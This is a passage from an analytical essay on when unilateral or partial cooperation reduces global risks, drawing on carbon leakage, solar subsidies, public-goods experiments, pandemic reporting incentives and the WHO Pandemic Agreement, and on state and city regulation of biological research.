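California has 11% of the market but, acting alone, would achieve only 3% of the saving from a nationwide rule. In the version published in 2012, Goulder and colleagues estimated that avoiding a ton of emissions costs about twice as much as it seems to when leakage is ignored.

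These figures are forecasts that nobody could check against sales. In May 2009 the Obama administration agreed to tighten the national standard to match the states' goals, and the fourteen states agreed to halt their plan. The state rule would have saved little fuel directly, but it helped produce a national rule that avoided most of the leakage between states. Goulder and colleagues ended their analysis with the same trade-off between the risk of leakage and the chance to speed up federal policy.

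A fixed cap on total emissions also cancels out one country's cuts. If Europe issues a fixed number of permits and one country closes its coal plants, other countries can use the permits it no longer needs. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) calls this the "waterbed effect" and puts it at 100% for a fixed cap, such as the European carbon market before 2018, meaning that other emissions under the cap rise by as much as the country cuts. A carbon tax doesn't have this effect, because one country's cuts don't free up permits for others.

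### Regional carbon markets

Leakage can also occur when neighboring places have no rule at all. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of carbon markets around the world, found that models predict an average leakage of 27%. The estimates ranged from 90% down to −8%, where the negative figure means that emissions outside the market fell too. Leakage dropped by nearly 5 percentage points for each additional 10% of world emissions a market covered.

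Since 2009, northeastern American states have required power plants to buy carbon dioxide permits through a market called the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. A consultants' simulation by Rudkevich and Tabors (2025), *Summary Impact of RGGI on Electricity Prices and Generation Fleet Operation*, found that the program now increases emissions on the electricity grid that Delaware, Maryland and New Jersey share with states outside it. At $20 a ton, permits add about $8 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from an efficient gas plant in New Jersey. A coal plant in a neighboring state outside the program emits more than twice as much per megawatt-hour but needs no permits, so the grid uses more of its power. In the simulation, the program cuts annual emissions from efficient gas plants by 3.5 million tons but raises those from other plants, mostly coal, by 6.3 million tons.

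That is an extreme estimate. It covers a single simulated year and omits the emissions cuts that states fund with some of the permit revenue. Studies of actual power plants are more favorable to the program. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that coal power fell inside the program while gas power rose in surrounding areas, so some generation moved, but to cleaner plants. *Power sector emissions under tightening carbon dioxide quotas* (Roach and Gittings, 2025) argued that earlier findings of leakage may be biased. Researchers disagree about how much has leaked, and the amount may have changed as permits became more expensive.

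The design of a rule matters as much as the territory it covers. A simulation that Chen and colleagues cite found 45% leakage from California's carbon market, but only 9% when the state counted emissions from imported electricity and banned "resource shuffling". In resource shuffling, suppliers send California their existing clean power and sell their dirty power elsewhere. The ban is hard to enforce, and *California's Cap-and-Trade Program and Emission Leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2024) found evidence consistent with some shuffling.

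The evidence on investment may be the most relevant to global catastrophic risks. In the studies of past behavior that Chen and colleagues combined, carbon markets had no significant effect on international trade in goods, but companies put more new investment outside the regulated area. Companies could do the same with new laboratories, since they can choose a lenient location for the next site without closing the old one.

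### Germany and the price of solar power

Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity in 2000, when solar panels were far too expensive to compete with coal. By 2004 the country accounted for more than half of the world market. Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016) explains that this spending raised panel prices at first, because demand exceeded supply while manufacturers rushed to build factories. In 2006 the Economist complained that Germany was buying up panels that sunnier countries could have used better. Prices collapsed once the factories were running, falling 75% between 2010 and 2015 alone.

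Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall in the cost of solar power was due to Germany. A common method assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the world's total capacity doubles. On that assumption, Germany caused about 46% of the fall from 2000 to 2009, and about a third of the fall up to 2015. But this calculation assumes that the whole decline came from building more panels, when silicon also became cheaper and China subsidized its manufacturers, who made two-thirds of the world's panels from 2010 to 2015.

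*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) tried to isolate how subsidies lead manufacturers to make solar panels that turn more sunlight into electricity. Such efficiency improvements explained between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs from 2010 to 2015. German subsidies encouraged some of these improvements, and 86% of the extra solar capacity that resulted was outside Germany. This means other countries received most of the benefit from that innovation, but it does not show that Germany caused most of the fall in prices.

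A first mover changes what other governments gain by acting if it makes protection cheaper, but not if it only sets an example. In the ten-country example used earlier to explain treaties, a measure cost each country that adopted it 6 billion dollars and gave every country 4 billion, so each did better by doing nothing. A country that adopts the measure as an example loses 2 billion, and the others still have no reason to follow. If it instead pays for research and factories that lower everyone's cost to 3 billion, each country gains 1 billion by adopting the measure, whatever the others do. If all ten adopt it, the pioneer receives 40 billion in benefits and pays 3 billion for its own adoption, so it could spend up to 37 billion on lowering the cost without losing money.

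This strategy suits dangers that a product can reduce, such as a disease for which companies could make a cheaper vaccine. It is harder to apply to weapons, because the main drawback of giving them up is losing an advantage over a rival.

### Laboratory games with a leader

Historians can rarely tell what would have happened without the first mover, but experimenters can run the same public-goods game with and without one. Players in these games decide how much of their own money to give to a common fund that benefits the whole group. *Leader-Selection Mechanisms and Matching Protocols in Public Goods Games* defines the leader as the player who gives first, while the others watch before deciding.

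*Not just like starting over* describes a typical design, with groups of four and 40 units of money for each player. Every unit given to the shared fund pays half a unit to each of the four. If nobody gives, each player ends with 40, and if everyone gives everything, each ends with 80. A leader who gives all 40 while the others give nothing ends with 20, and the others end with 60. The leader ends with more than the original 40 only if the other three respond by giving more than 40 units between them.

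Leaders often raise contributions, but not always. *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?* found that groups with a leader cooperated more and earned more. In *The Integrative Effects of Leading by Example and Follower Traits*, the average contribution was 3.99 in teams whose leader gave little, 6.37 in teams with a moderate leader and 8.10 in teams with a generous one. The control group averaged 8.14, so stingy leaders lowered contributions and generous leaders did not raise them.

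How the leader gets the position also matters. *How to Select the Leader in a One-Shot Public Goods Game* found that groups gave less than a baseline group when any number of players could volunteer to lead, probably because each leader felt less responsible when there were several. Drawing a single leader at random from the volunteers worked better.

Governments differ in wealth and in what they know, and two experiments tested how such differences change a leader's effect on others. *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity and Incomplete Information* (Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden, 2007) reports a game in which players had unequal amounts of money. Leaders still raised contributions, but by less than when everyone had the same amount, and they had almost no effect when players did not know how the money was distributed. *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in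 Voluntary Contribution Games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) varied who knew what the shared fund was worth. A leader raised contributions if only the leader knew, because others took the leader's gift as a sign that giving was worthwhile, but had no effect on the total when everybody knew.

That result fits the ozone case. European governments could read the same research on CFCs as the Americans, so they learned nothing new about the danger from the American ban.

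### Games with a catastrophic threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg designed a game that is closer to a worldwide disaster. Each of ten players could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and make pledges beforehand, but neither was binding.

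When everyone knows the threshold, fear of disaster can keep players cooperating. If each player gives 15 chips, the group reaches the threshold of 150 exactly. A player who instead holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95 but loses €15, so each player does better by keeping the promise.

The incentive disappears when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 return, a chip is worth €0.20 to each player and €2 to all ten together, but it costs the player who gives it €1. The group would gain if everyone gave more, but each player does better by keeping the chip.

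The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups usually avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often succeeded when uncertainty about the threshold was small. By the arithmetic above, the dividing line is a range of about 16 chips, beyond which one more €1 chip is worth less than €1 to the player who gives it.

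Most global catastrophic risks have no known threshold. For example, nobody knows how many unsafe laboratories would make a pandemic inevitable, and there may be no such number. A generous first contribution in this game doesn't remove that uncertainty, so the other players still gain by holding back.

These experiments isolate incentives well, but they are a weak guide to how strongly governments will respond. The players are mostly students who risk a few euros for an hour or so. Governments negotiate for years, answer to voters and industries, and can reward or threaten one another. There are nearly 200 of them, and they can't always see what the others contribute. Players who contribute first also can't make it cheaper for others to contribute, as Germany in effect helped to do.

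### What separated the successes from the failures

The first moves that held up best required little sacrifice from the governments that made them. Nixon's decision remained sensible even while the Soviet Union was cheating, and Kennedy's promise would have lapsed if the Soviet Union had tested. A government whose move makes sense only if others follow takes a much larger gamble, because it has to predict their response.

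The first mover and other governments also have to be able to check on each other. The ban on atmospheric tests lasted because an explosion was easy to detect. Biological weapons were easy to hide, and so are most of the risks that worry Bostrom. In such cases a first mover could offer to let foreign inspectors in, which Nixon's order did not do. That would at least answer the suspicion that Alibek described.

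Others need their own reason to follow a unilateral move. Lower costs gave them one for solar power, and fear of fallout gave both superpowers one in 1963. The American government had no such reason in 1985, and a generous example was not enough to make it follow.

Finally, a national average or cap must not cancel the gain. This condition is easier to meet for most catastrophic risks than for climate change. No law sets a national total for laboratory danger, for example, so safer virus laboratories in California would not entitle laboratories in Nevada to take more risks. A state rule could still cause ordinary leakage, but it would avoid the mechanism that accounted for most of the loss in Goulder's simulation.

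## Can partial cooperation stop a pandemic?

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons made the world safer even though the Soviet Union kept its own program. Such partial success may not be enough against a contagious disease, so pandemics are a standard example of a risk that needs a worldwide rule. But pandemic policy includes tasks of several different types in Barrett's classification.

| Task | Type of good | What a few willing governments can achieve |
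|---|---|---|
| Detecting and containing an outbreak | Weakest link | A delay, which one failure elsewhere can undo |
| Developing a vaccine | Single best effort | Success for everyone, if one team succeeds |
| Stockpiles and hospital capacity | Mostly national or local | Protection for their own people |

Vaccine development needs the least cooperation. A Chinese laboratory published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine on December 2. The United States committed up to $18 billion to vaccines and treatments. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending would pay for itself by saving 1,800 Americans. The German company BioNTech developed that first vaccine with Pfizer. This supports Lerner's case for several independent teams. Modelers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million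 deaths worldwide in their first year.

Everyone can benefit from a vaccine's design, but each dose can go to only one person. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

Containment is much harder for a few countries, but they can delay a pandemic's arrival at their borders. If an epidemic abroad doubles every three days and a country turns away 90% of infected travelers, the number who get in will reach any given level about ten days later, because the epidemic needs 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. Turning away 99% makes the delay about twenty days.

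New Zealand gained far more time. It closed its border in March 2020, eliminated the virus at home by June, and kept it rare until most adults were vaccinated with vaccines developed in other countries. This is partial cooperation at its most successful, but New Zealand is a remote island country with few arrivals to control.

Stockpiles and hospital beds mainly protect the people who live near them, so a government has good reason to pay for its own. Governments often neglect them anyway. Early in 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, though officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. State governors bid against one another for supplies, and by late April about 80 governments had restricted exports of medical goods.

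### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox is the only human disease the world has eradicated, and it was unusually easy to contain. The virus had no animal host, and most patients had a visible rash when they were infectious. One dose of a heat-resistant vaccine gave years of protection. Health workers could find each patient, isolate them and vaccinate the people around them. Covid-19 spreads before symptoms appear and also infects animals, so the same method could not have eradicated it.

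In 1966 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) members, approved $2.4 million a year for an intensified campaign. The budget passed by only two votes, after several large contributors objected to the increase.

International aid of about $98 million covered only a third of the cost. The infected countries paid most of the rest, roughly $200 million. The United States funded a campaign in about twenty countries of West and Central Africa, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The two superpowers cooperated on this while competing in almost everything else.

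The total cost of about $298 million was less than three months of the yearly benefit, which Barrett put at $1.35 billion. If that benefit continues indefinitely and is discounted at 3% a year, it is worth about $45 billion, or 150 times the cost.

The countries where smallpox lasted longest had weaker reasons to eradicate it. In Ethiopia the usual form of the disease killed about 1% of patients, and the health ministry was more concerned about malaria. Many people lived more than a day's walk from a road. Ethiopia began its campaign only in 1971, with foreign money, vehicles and volunteers. By the time it found its last case in 1976, the virus had spread to Somalia, where WHO had to send staff and equipment in 1977. Outsiders paid because the full benefit of eradication depended on eliminating the last few cases.

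Concealment was another danger. In the early 1970s Iran did not report a smallpox outbreak. The virus spread to Iraq, and a pilgrim carried it from there to Yugoslavia in 1972, where it infected 175 people and killed 35. The Yugoslav government vaccinated about 18 million people in response.

### The duty to report and the reasons to hide

WHO's International Health Regulations are the closest thing to a worldwide rule on outbreaks. They bind 196 parties, including Liechtenstein and the Holy See, which are not WHO members. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 for months. The 2005 version requires governments to assess an urgent event within 48 hours and to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that it may be an international emergency. Governments must also maintain the laboratories and staff to detect such events.

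The Regulations contain no penalties. A dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. By 2014, two years after the original deadline, only 64 parties had told WHO that they had the required capacities.

Countries that report outbreaks can lose a lot of money. In 1994 an outbreak of plague in India killed fewer than 60 people but cost the country perhaps $2 billion in lost trade and tourism. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the Covid virus, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its good science.

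Suppose a health ministry finds a cluster of an unknown disease. The chance of a pandemic is 5% if it stays silent and 1% if it reports at once and gets help. A pandemic would cost the country $20 billion and the world $10 trillion, and reporting would bring travel and trade bans that cost the country $2 billion. Reporting would cut the country's expected pandemic losses by only $0.8 billion (4% of $20 billion), less than the cost of the bans, so a government that considers only its own losses stays silent. Its silence raises the world's expected losses by $400 billion.

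Paying the country more than $1.2 billion to report would solve the problem, and the world would gain more than 300 times what it paid. Independent detection could also solve it, because silence may not avoid the bans if outsiders would probably discover the outbreak anyway, though too late to contain it. In this example, the government is better off reporting if the chance of discovery is above 60%.

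The 2005 Regulations rely on discovery by letting WHO act on unofficial sources, such as news reports and doctors' messages, and ask the government to confirm them. Compensation has never worked on the necessary scale. The World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds paid about $196 million to 64 poor countries in April 2020, but the payment depended on how far a disease had spread, so it did not reward early warnings.

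Other governments have also ignored the part of the International Health Regulations that protects countries that report outbreaks. The Regulations allow a country to go beyond WHO's advice on travel and trade if it can justify the extra measures on health grounds. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, 58 countries had travel measures that exceeded or disregarded WHO's recommendations, according to one study. Such measures give governments a reason to delay reporting future outbreaks.

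### Indonesia's flu samples

Early in 2007 Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than almost any other country, stopped sending samples of the virus to WHO's laboratories. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it expected that Indonesians would be unable to afford it. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a country owns the viruses found on its territory.

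Other governments accused Indonesia of endangering everyone, since laboratories need fresh samples to track a virus and update vaccines. But Indonesia had probably broken no rule, because the Regulations clearly require governments to share information but are less clear about samples. Indonesia's complaint about vaccines also proved justified, since rich countries had advance contracts for most of the early supply in the 2009 flu pandemic.

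In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework for sharing pandemic flu viruses. Companies that use the samples help pay for the laboratory network and sign contracts reserving part of their future vaccine production for WHO. Indonesia's refusal to share samples led to this worldwide agreement because other countries needed them. A country with no dangerous virus and no vaccine industry would have had no leverage. The framework covers only influenza, so no such arrangement existed for the virus that caused Covid-19.

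### What reviews of Covid-19 found

WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, from a notice on the city health commission's website. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before another laboratory published it on January 11. Using a model, researchers at the University of Southampton estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its restrictions one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. The estimated reductions are large because an epidemic that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week.

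An independent panel requested by WHO's members and led by Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia published its review in May 2021. The panel thought WHO could have declared an emergency on January 22, 2020, eight days earlier than it did. But it also called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen after the declaration. Declaring an emergency sooner therefore helps only if governments respond.

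A separate committee reviewed the Regulations and concluded that many countries had failed to comply, especially with the duty to prepare, and that this helped turn the outbreak into a long emergency. Governments also ignored the travel rules. Global health lawyers wrote in the Lancet in February 2020 that as many as two-thirds of the countries with extra travel measures had not reported them to WHO, though the Regulations require it.

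Death rates varied widely between countries. WHO estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021. Peru had about 437 excess deaths a year per 100,000 people and the United States about 140, while New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected. Wealth and formal preparation did not explain the differences. A 2019 index by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University had ranked the United States first for preparedness, and the independent panel found that such rankings predicted little about how countries performed.

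Results within the United States varied almost as much. A 2023 Lancet study compared states' death rates up to July 2022, adjusted for age and existing illness. Arizona had 581 Covid deaths per 100,000 people and Hawaii had 147, compared with 372 for the country as a whole. States with less poverty and more trust between people did better. Hawaii had also required travelers to quarantine for 14 days, including those from other states, which is practical for a state that people reach almost entirely by air.

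National and local choices greatly affected how many people died, even though the virus eventually reached nearly every country. These choices can reduce the harm from a pandemic that has already started, but preventing one depends on the country where it begins.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, after three years of talks. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The Agreement requires each member to plan for pandemics, strengthen its surveillance and manage the risks from laboratories, but many of these duties apply only "subject to the availability of resources" (WHO, 2025). The body that will support compliance must be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations, so the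 design does little about the incentive to hide an outbreak.

Article 12, the most ambitious part, provides for a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices.

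Companies made about 11 billion Covid vaccine doses in 2021. A 20% share would have been 2.2 billion doses, with at least 1.1 billion of them free. COVAX, the program that WHO and its partners set up to supply poorer countries, delivered roughly 0.9 billion that year. The share would also come from current production, so poorer countries could receive doses from the first batches, which rich countries would otherwise buy almost entirely.

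The Agreement leaves the details of this system to an annex, which the Assembly must adopt before any country can sign. Then 60 countries must ratify the Agreement before it takes effect. Settling the annex first suits countries that are likely to find new pathogens but have no vaccine industry. Their samples are their main bargaining power, as Indonesia showed, and they would lose some of it if they accepted the other duties first. Countries with large drug companies want the samples, so neither side will commit before the other does.

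Ramakrishnan (2026) described the disagreements after the September round of talks in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. The article was published by Third World Network, an advocacy group that favors developing countries, but it reports the positions in detail. The negotiators agree on combining a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. Many developing countries want a closed definition so that everyone knows what the system covers, while most developed countries want a broader one.

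Countries also disagree about how soon they should have to notify WHO. Many developed countries want governments to do so within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. This would be stricter than the International Health Regulations, under which the 24 hours begin only after a government has assessed the event. The European Union fears that without the stricter rule, a country might find such a pathogen and keep quiet because nobody is ill yet. Other countries want to assess the risk first, because their scientists may find a new virus in remote wildlife that poses no immediate danger.

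The hardest question is whether sharing will be a legal obligation. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause a smaller emergency, but without promising vaccines at that stage. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that governments would not accept a duty to share on those terms. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a "federated model" proposed by African countries, in which samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them. Manufacturers could get access only after accepting the supplier's terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Algeria, speaking for the African group, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience".

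The negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026, and WHO (2026) announced on May 1 that they needed more time. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November they reaffirmed their plan to finish for the Assembly of May 2027. The French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou, who has returned to help lead the talks, had warned in September that long negotiations lose the people who understand them. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) also quotes a former Ethiopian health minister recalling that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the earlier talks, while an African country might send one or two.

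WHO's tobacco treaty, the only earlier agreement of this type, took 21 months to come into force. At the same pace, success in May 2027 would not bring the Pandemic Agreement into force until early 2029, about nine years after Covid-19 began to spread.

The vaccine-sharing system does not need every country to join, which makes it better suited to partial cooperation than the duty to report. Manufacturers would sign contracts directly with WHO, so an American company could in principle take part even though its government has stayed out. But the US government could restrict exports in an emergency, as many governments did in 2020.

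### The American withdrawal

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, by the Department of Health and Human Services, dates the formal exit to January 22, 2026, after the required year's notice. The U.S. government ended all funding, recalled its staff and left WHO's working groups.

WHO and some American lawyers dispute whether the withdrawal is complete. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it allowed the country to leave after giving one year's notice and meeting its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. The United States had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, which Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* put at $260 million. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts them at $278 million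 and reports that WHO considers the exit incomplete until the United States pays. A senior HHS official told ABC News (2026) that WHO's constitution does not oblige the country to pay. The law professor Lawrence Gostin argued in Fortune (2026) that a president cannot leave without an act of Congress. The dispute has little practical effect, since the United States is neither paying nor taking part.

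The United States had separately rejected the latest amendments to the Regulations, which WHO's members adopted in 2024. Countries had to object by July 19, 2025, or accept them. HHS and the State Department objected on July 18; Italy also objected. The amendments took effect for most other countries on September 19, 2025. They add a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", a funding mechanism for poorer countries and a committee to help governments comply. In 2022, the Biden administration had proposed 13 changes to make reporting faster and clearer. Rejecting the amendments did not cancel the 2005 duty to report within 24 hours.

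The withdrawal also left WHO without American funding, which had made up about a fifth of its operating budget. WHO's members agreed in May 2025 to raise their fixed dues by 20%, but cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. According to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026), China is now the largest payer of fixed dues, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. Others have replaced part of the American contribution, roughly as Olson's theory of shared goods predicts when the largest contributor leaves.

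American officials plan to replace WHO with direct agreements with other countries. Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda signed health agreements with the United States in December 2025, but a Kenyan court then suspended the sharing of health data under Kenya's. In January 2026, Gostin doubted that more than a couple of dozen countries would sign. He was skeptical about African countries, even though these three had already signed, and thought it almost laughable to expect China to sign.

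A few good partners may be enough for vaccine research, but early warning requires agreements with the countries where outbreaks are likely to start. An agreement with the United States alone also does not protect a government from other countries' travel bans.

### The sovereignty objection

Opponents of the Agreement and the amended Regulations say both transfer power from voters to unelected officials. In their joint statement of July 2025, HHS and the State Department said they would "prevent international bureaucrats from shaping U.S. domestic policies". They complained of vague terms, pressure to adopt digital health documents and WHO's susceptibility to political influence, most notably from China. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the Assembly in May 2025 that the Agreement would lock in the faults of WHO's response to Covid-19.

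HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the amended Regulations would let WHO "order global lockdowns". This is false, because the Regulations define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. Article 22 of the Agreement likewise gives WHO no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, and it names travel bans, vaccine mandates and lockdowns as examples. Article 3 affirms each state's right to make its own laws. A country may also leave the Agreement two years after joining, with one year's notice.

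This reply does not answer Kennedy's more careful objection that many provisions, though non-binding, are hard for countries to resist in practice. The global health lawyer Ayelet Berman, who rejected the claim about lockdowns, agreed in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) that a government that ignores the advice may face international scrutiny and political backlash. But that pressure is weak, since many countries closed their borders in 2020 against WHO's advice and suffered no penalty.

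Kennedy also blamed WHO for failing to enforce the older Regulations against China. Gostin, who helped draft the amendments, replied that Kennedy could not condemn both enforcement and the lack of it. The two complaints conflict because a WHO that could compel China to open its hospital records would need a similar power over the United States. The clauses that answer the sovereignty objection also prevent the Agreement from forcing a reluctant government to report.

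### What American states can do instead

Several American states have tried to fill part of the gap. California, Oregon and Washington announced the West Coast Health Alliance in September 2025, and Hawaii soon joined. A group of northeastern states formed a similar partnership that month. In October, 14 governors and the governor of Guam set up the Governors Public Health Alliance to share data, plan for emergencies and buy supplies together. The immediate reason was distrust of federal vaccine advice under Kennedy. The West Coast states issued their own recommendations on Covid, flu and other vaccines, and California changed its law to rely on medical societies' guidance.

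The day after the American withdrawal from WHO, California announced that it had joined WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network. The network connects several hundred public health agencies, laboratories and universities, which exchange information and send experts to outbreaks. Illinois and New York City's health department joined within weeks. WHO could admit all three because the network's members are technical institutions and do not have to be countries.

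States already control much of the response once a disease has arrived. They can test wastewater, run laboratories, isolate patients, require vaccination for school and keep their own stocks of masks. California has more people than most WHO members, so its size is not the obstacle. By joining together, states can also avoid bidding against each other for supplies, as they did in 2020, and share the fixed cost of expert staff.

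The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and only nations and regional organizations such as the European Union can join the Pandemic Agreement. A state cannot vote in the Assembly, decide which vaccines are safe enough to sell, or control international flights, and mainland states cannot realistically check everyone who drives in from a neighbor. If the federal government stops receiving early warnings, the outbreak network can pass some to California, but California cannot offer a foreign government much in return for reporting an outbreak.

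## Which governments know enough to write the rules?

American states cannot sign treaties, but they can regulate the laboratories and companies within their borders. Ball and Rozenshtein doubt that states can hire the experts they need. Two cases test that doubt, because local governments began regulating gene-splicing in the 1970s and advanced AI in 2025, both times before Congress did.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

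By 1973 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumor virus might escape and spread among people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger.

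In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. A P3 laboratory limits who can enter and keeps its air pressure lower than the pressure outside, so that air leaks in instead of out.

Only laboratories that took federal research money had to follow the guidelines, so a drug company that paid for its own experiments could ignore them. In 1977 members of Congress proposed bills to cover every laboratory, but none passed, partly because biologists lobbied against them and new evidence made the danger look smaller.

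### The Cambridge review board

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban the research. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes two crowded hearings in June and July 1976. At the second, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment, and set up a citizens' board to study them.

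The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board had seven to nine members, depending on the account. They included a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a former city councillor, a nun who worked as a nurse, an environmental policy scholar from Tufts University and a doctor qualified in infectious diseases. According to Cambridge Day, none had experience of biological research. For four months they met twice a week and worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They also visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the biologist Phillip Sharp explained what the researchers planned to do.

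The board unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the council agreed in February 1977 and that even Vellucci voted for the ordinance. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology in the City* required every institution to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city Biohazards Committee and train all its laboratory staff. It covered institutions with or without federal money, so within Cambridge it closed the largest gap in the NIH guidelines.

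The moratorium did drive some research away. Gizmodo recounts that the council's three-month moratorium lasted six, and that Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard professor, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy. But he later returned to Harvard, and the Swiss company Biogen, which Sharp had co-founded, opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982. *From Controversy to Cure* attributes that choice to the city's clear rules, and recalls that Vellucci attended the opening and declared that he had no fear of recombinant DNA "as long as it paid taxes". Cambridge became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. The ordinance may deserve little of the credit, since the city's universities would have attracted companies anyway, but it did not stop the growth.

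Cambridge's citizens succeeded partly because NIH had already written safety rules, so the board only had to judge whether they were adequate and what to add. The city still builds on the federal rules. Under the Cambridge Public Health Department's current *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), amendments to the federal guidelines apply in Cambridge unless the health commissioner acts on them within sixty days.

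The Cambridge case is weaker evidence about how a city would handle a truly dangerous technology. Decades of experience suggest that ordinary gene-splicing carried little risk, so nobody knows whether the board would have recognized a serious threat. Cambridge also had leading experts on both sides of the debate within walking distance, including the Harvard biologist Ruth Hubbard, who opposed the work. And the council had asked the board to consider public health only within the city, although an escaped organism might have spread much farther.

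### Risky pathogens and mail-order DNA

Nearly fifty years later, federal rules on the riskiest biological research still depended heavily on who paid for the work. Federal law binds every laboratory that holds any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. But the main rules on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more contagious or deadly, were conditions of federal funding.

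On May 5, 2025, a day before a stricter Biden-era funding policy was due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it within 120 days. He also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and suspended it at home until the new policy was ready. Officials had 180 days to plan how to govern research that received no federal money. The agencies missed the 120-day deadline, so funding stayed suspended with no new rules in place, even though the government had many of the world's best virologists.

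Florida had acted two years earlier, in 2023, when it banned research likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, whoever funds it. Its legislators did not need their own virologists, because their definition closely follows a 2017 federal policy, and the ban also covers any work that a federal agency has found to create such a pathogen. Checking compliance is much harder. Florida requires researchers who apply for state or local money to disclose such work, but a privately funded laboratory that misjudged its own experiment might go unnoticed.

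Rules on mail-order DNA have a similar gap. Careful sellers screen orders by comparing them with the genes of dangerous pathogens and checking who the buyer is. A consortium of companies that screen says its members have about 80% of the market. A 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal grants to buy only from sellers that screen, but Trump's order told officials to revise it within 90 days, and they missed that deadline too. In 2025 no federal statute required every seller to screen. A state could require this by adopting the international screening standard published in 2024, but judging whether a seller's list of dangerous sequences was good enough would be harder.

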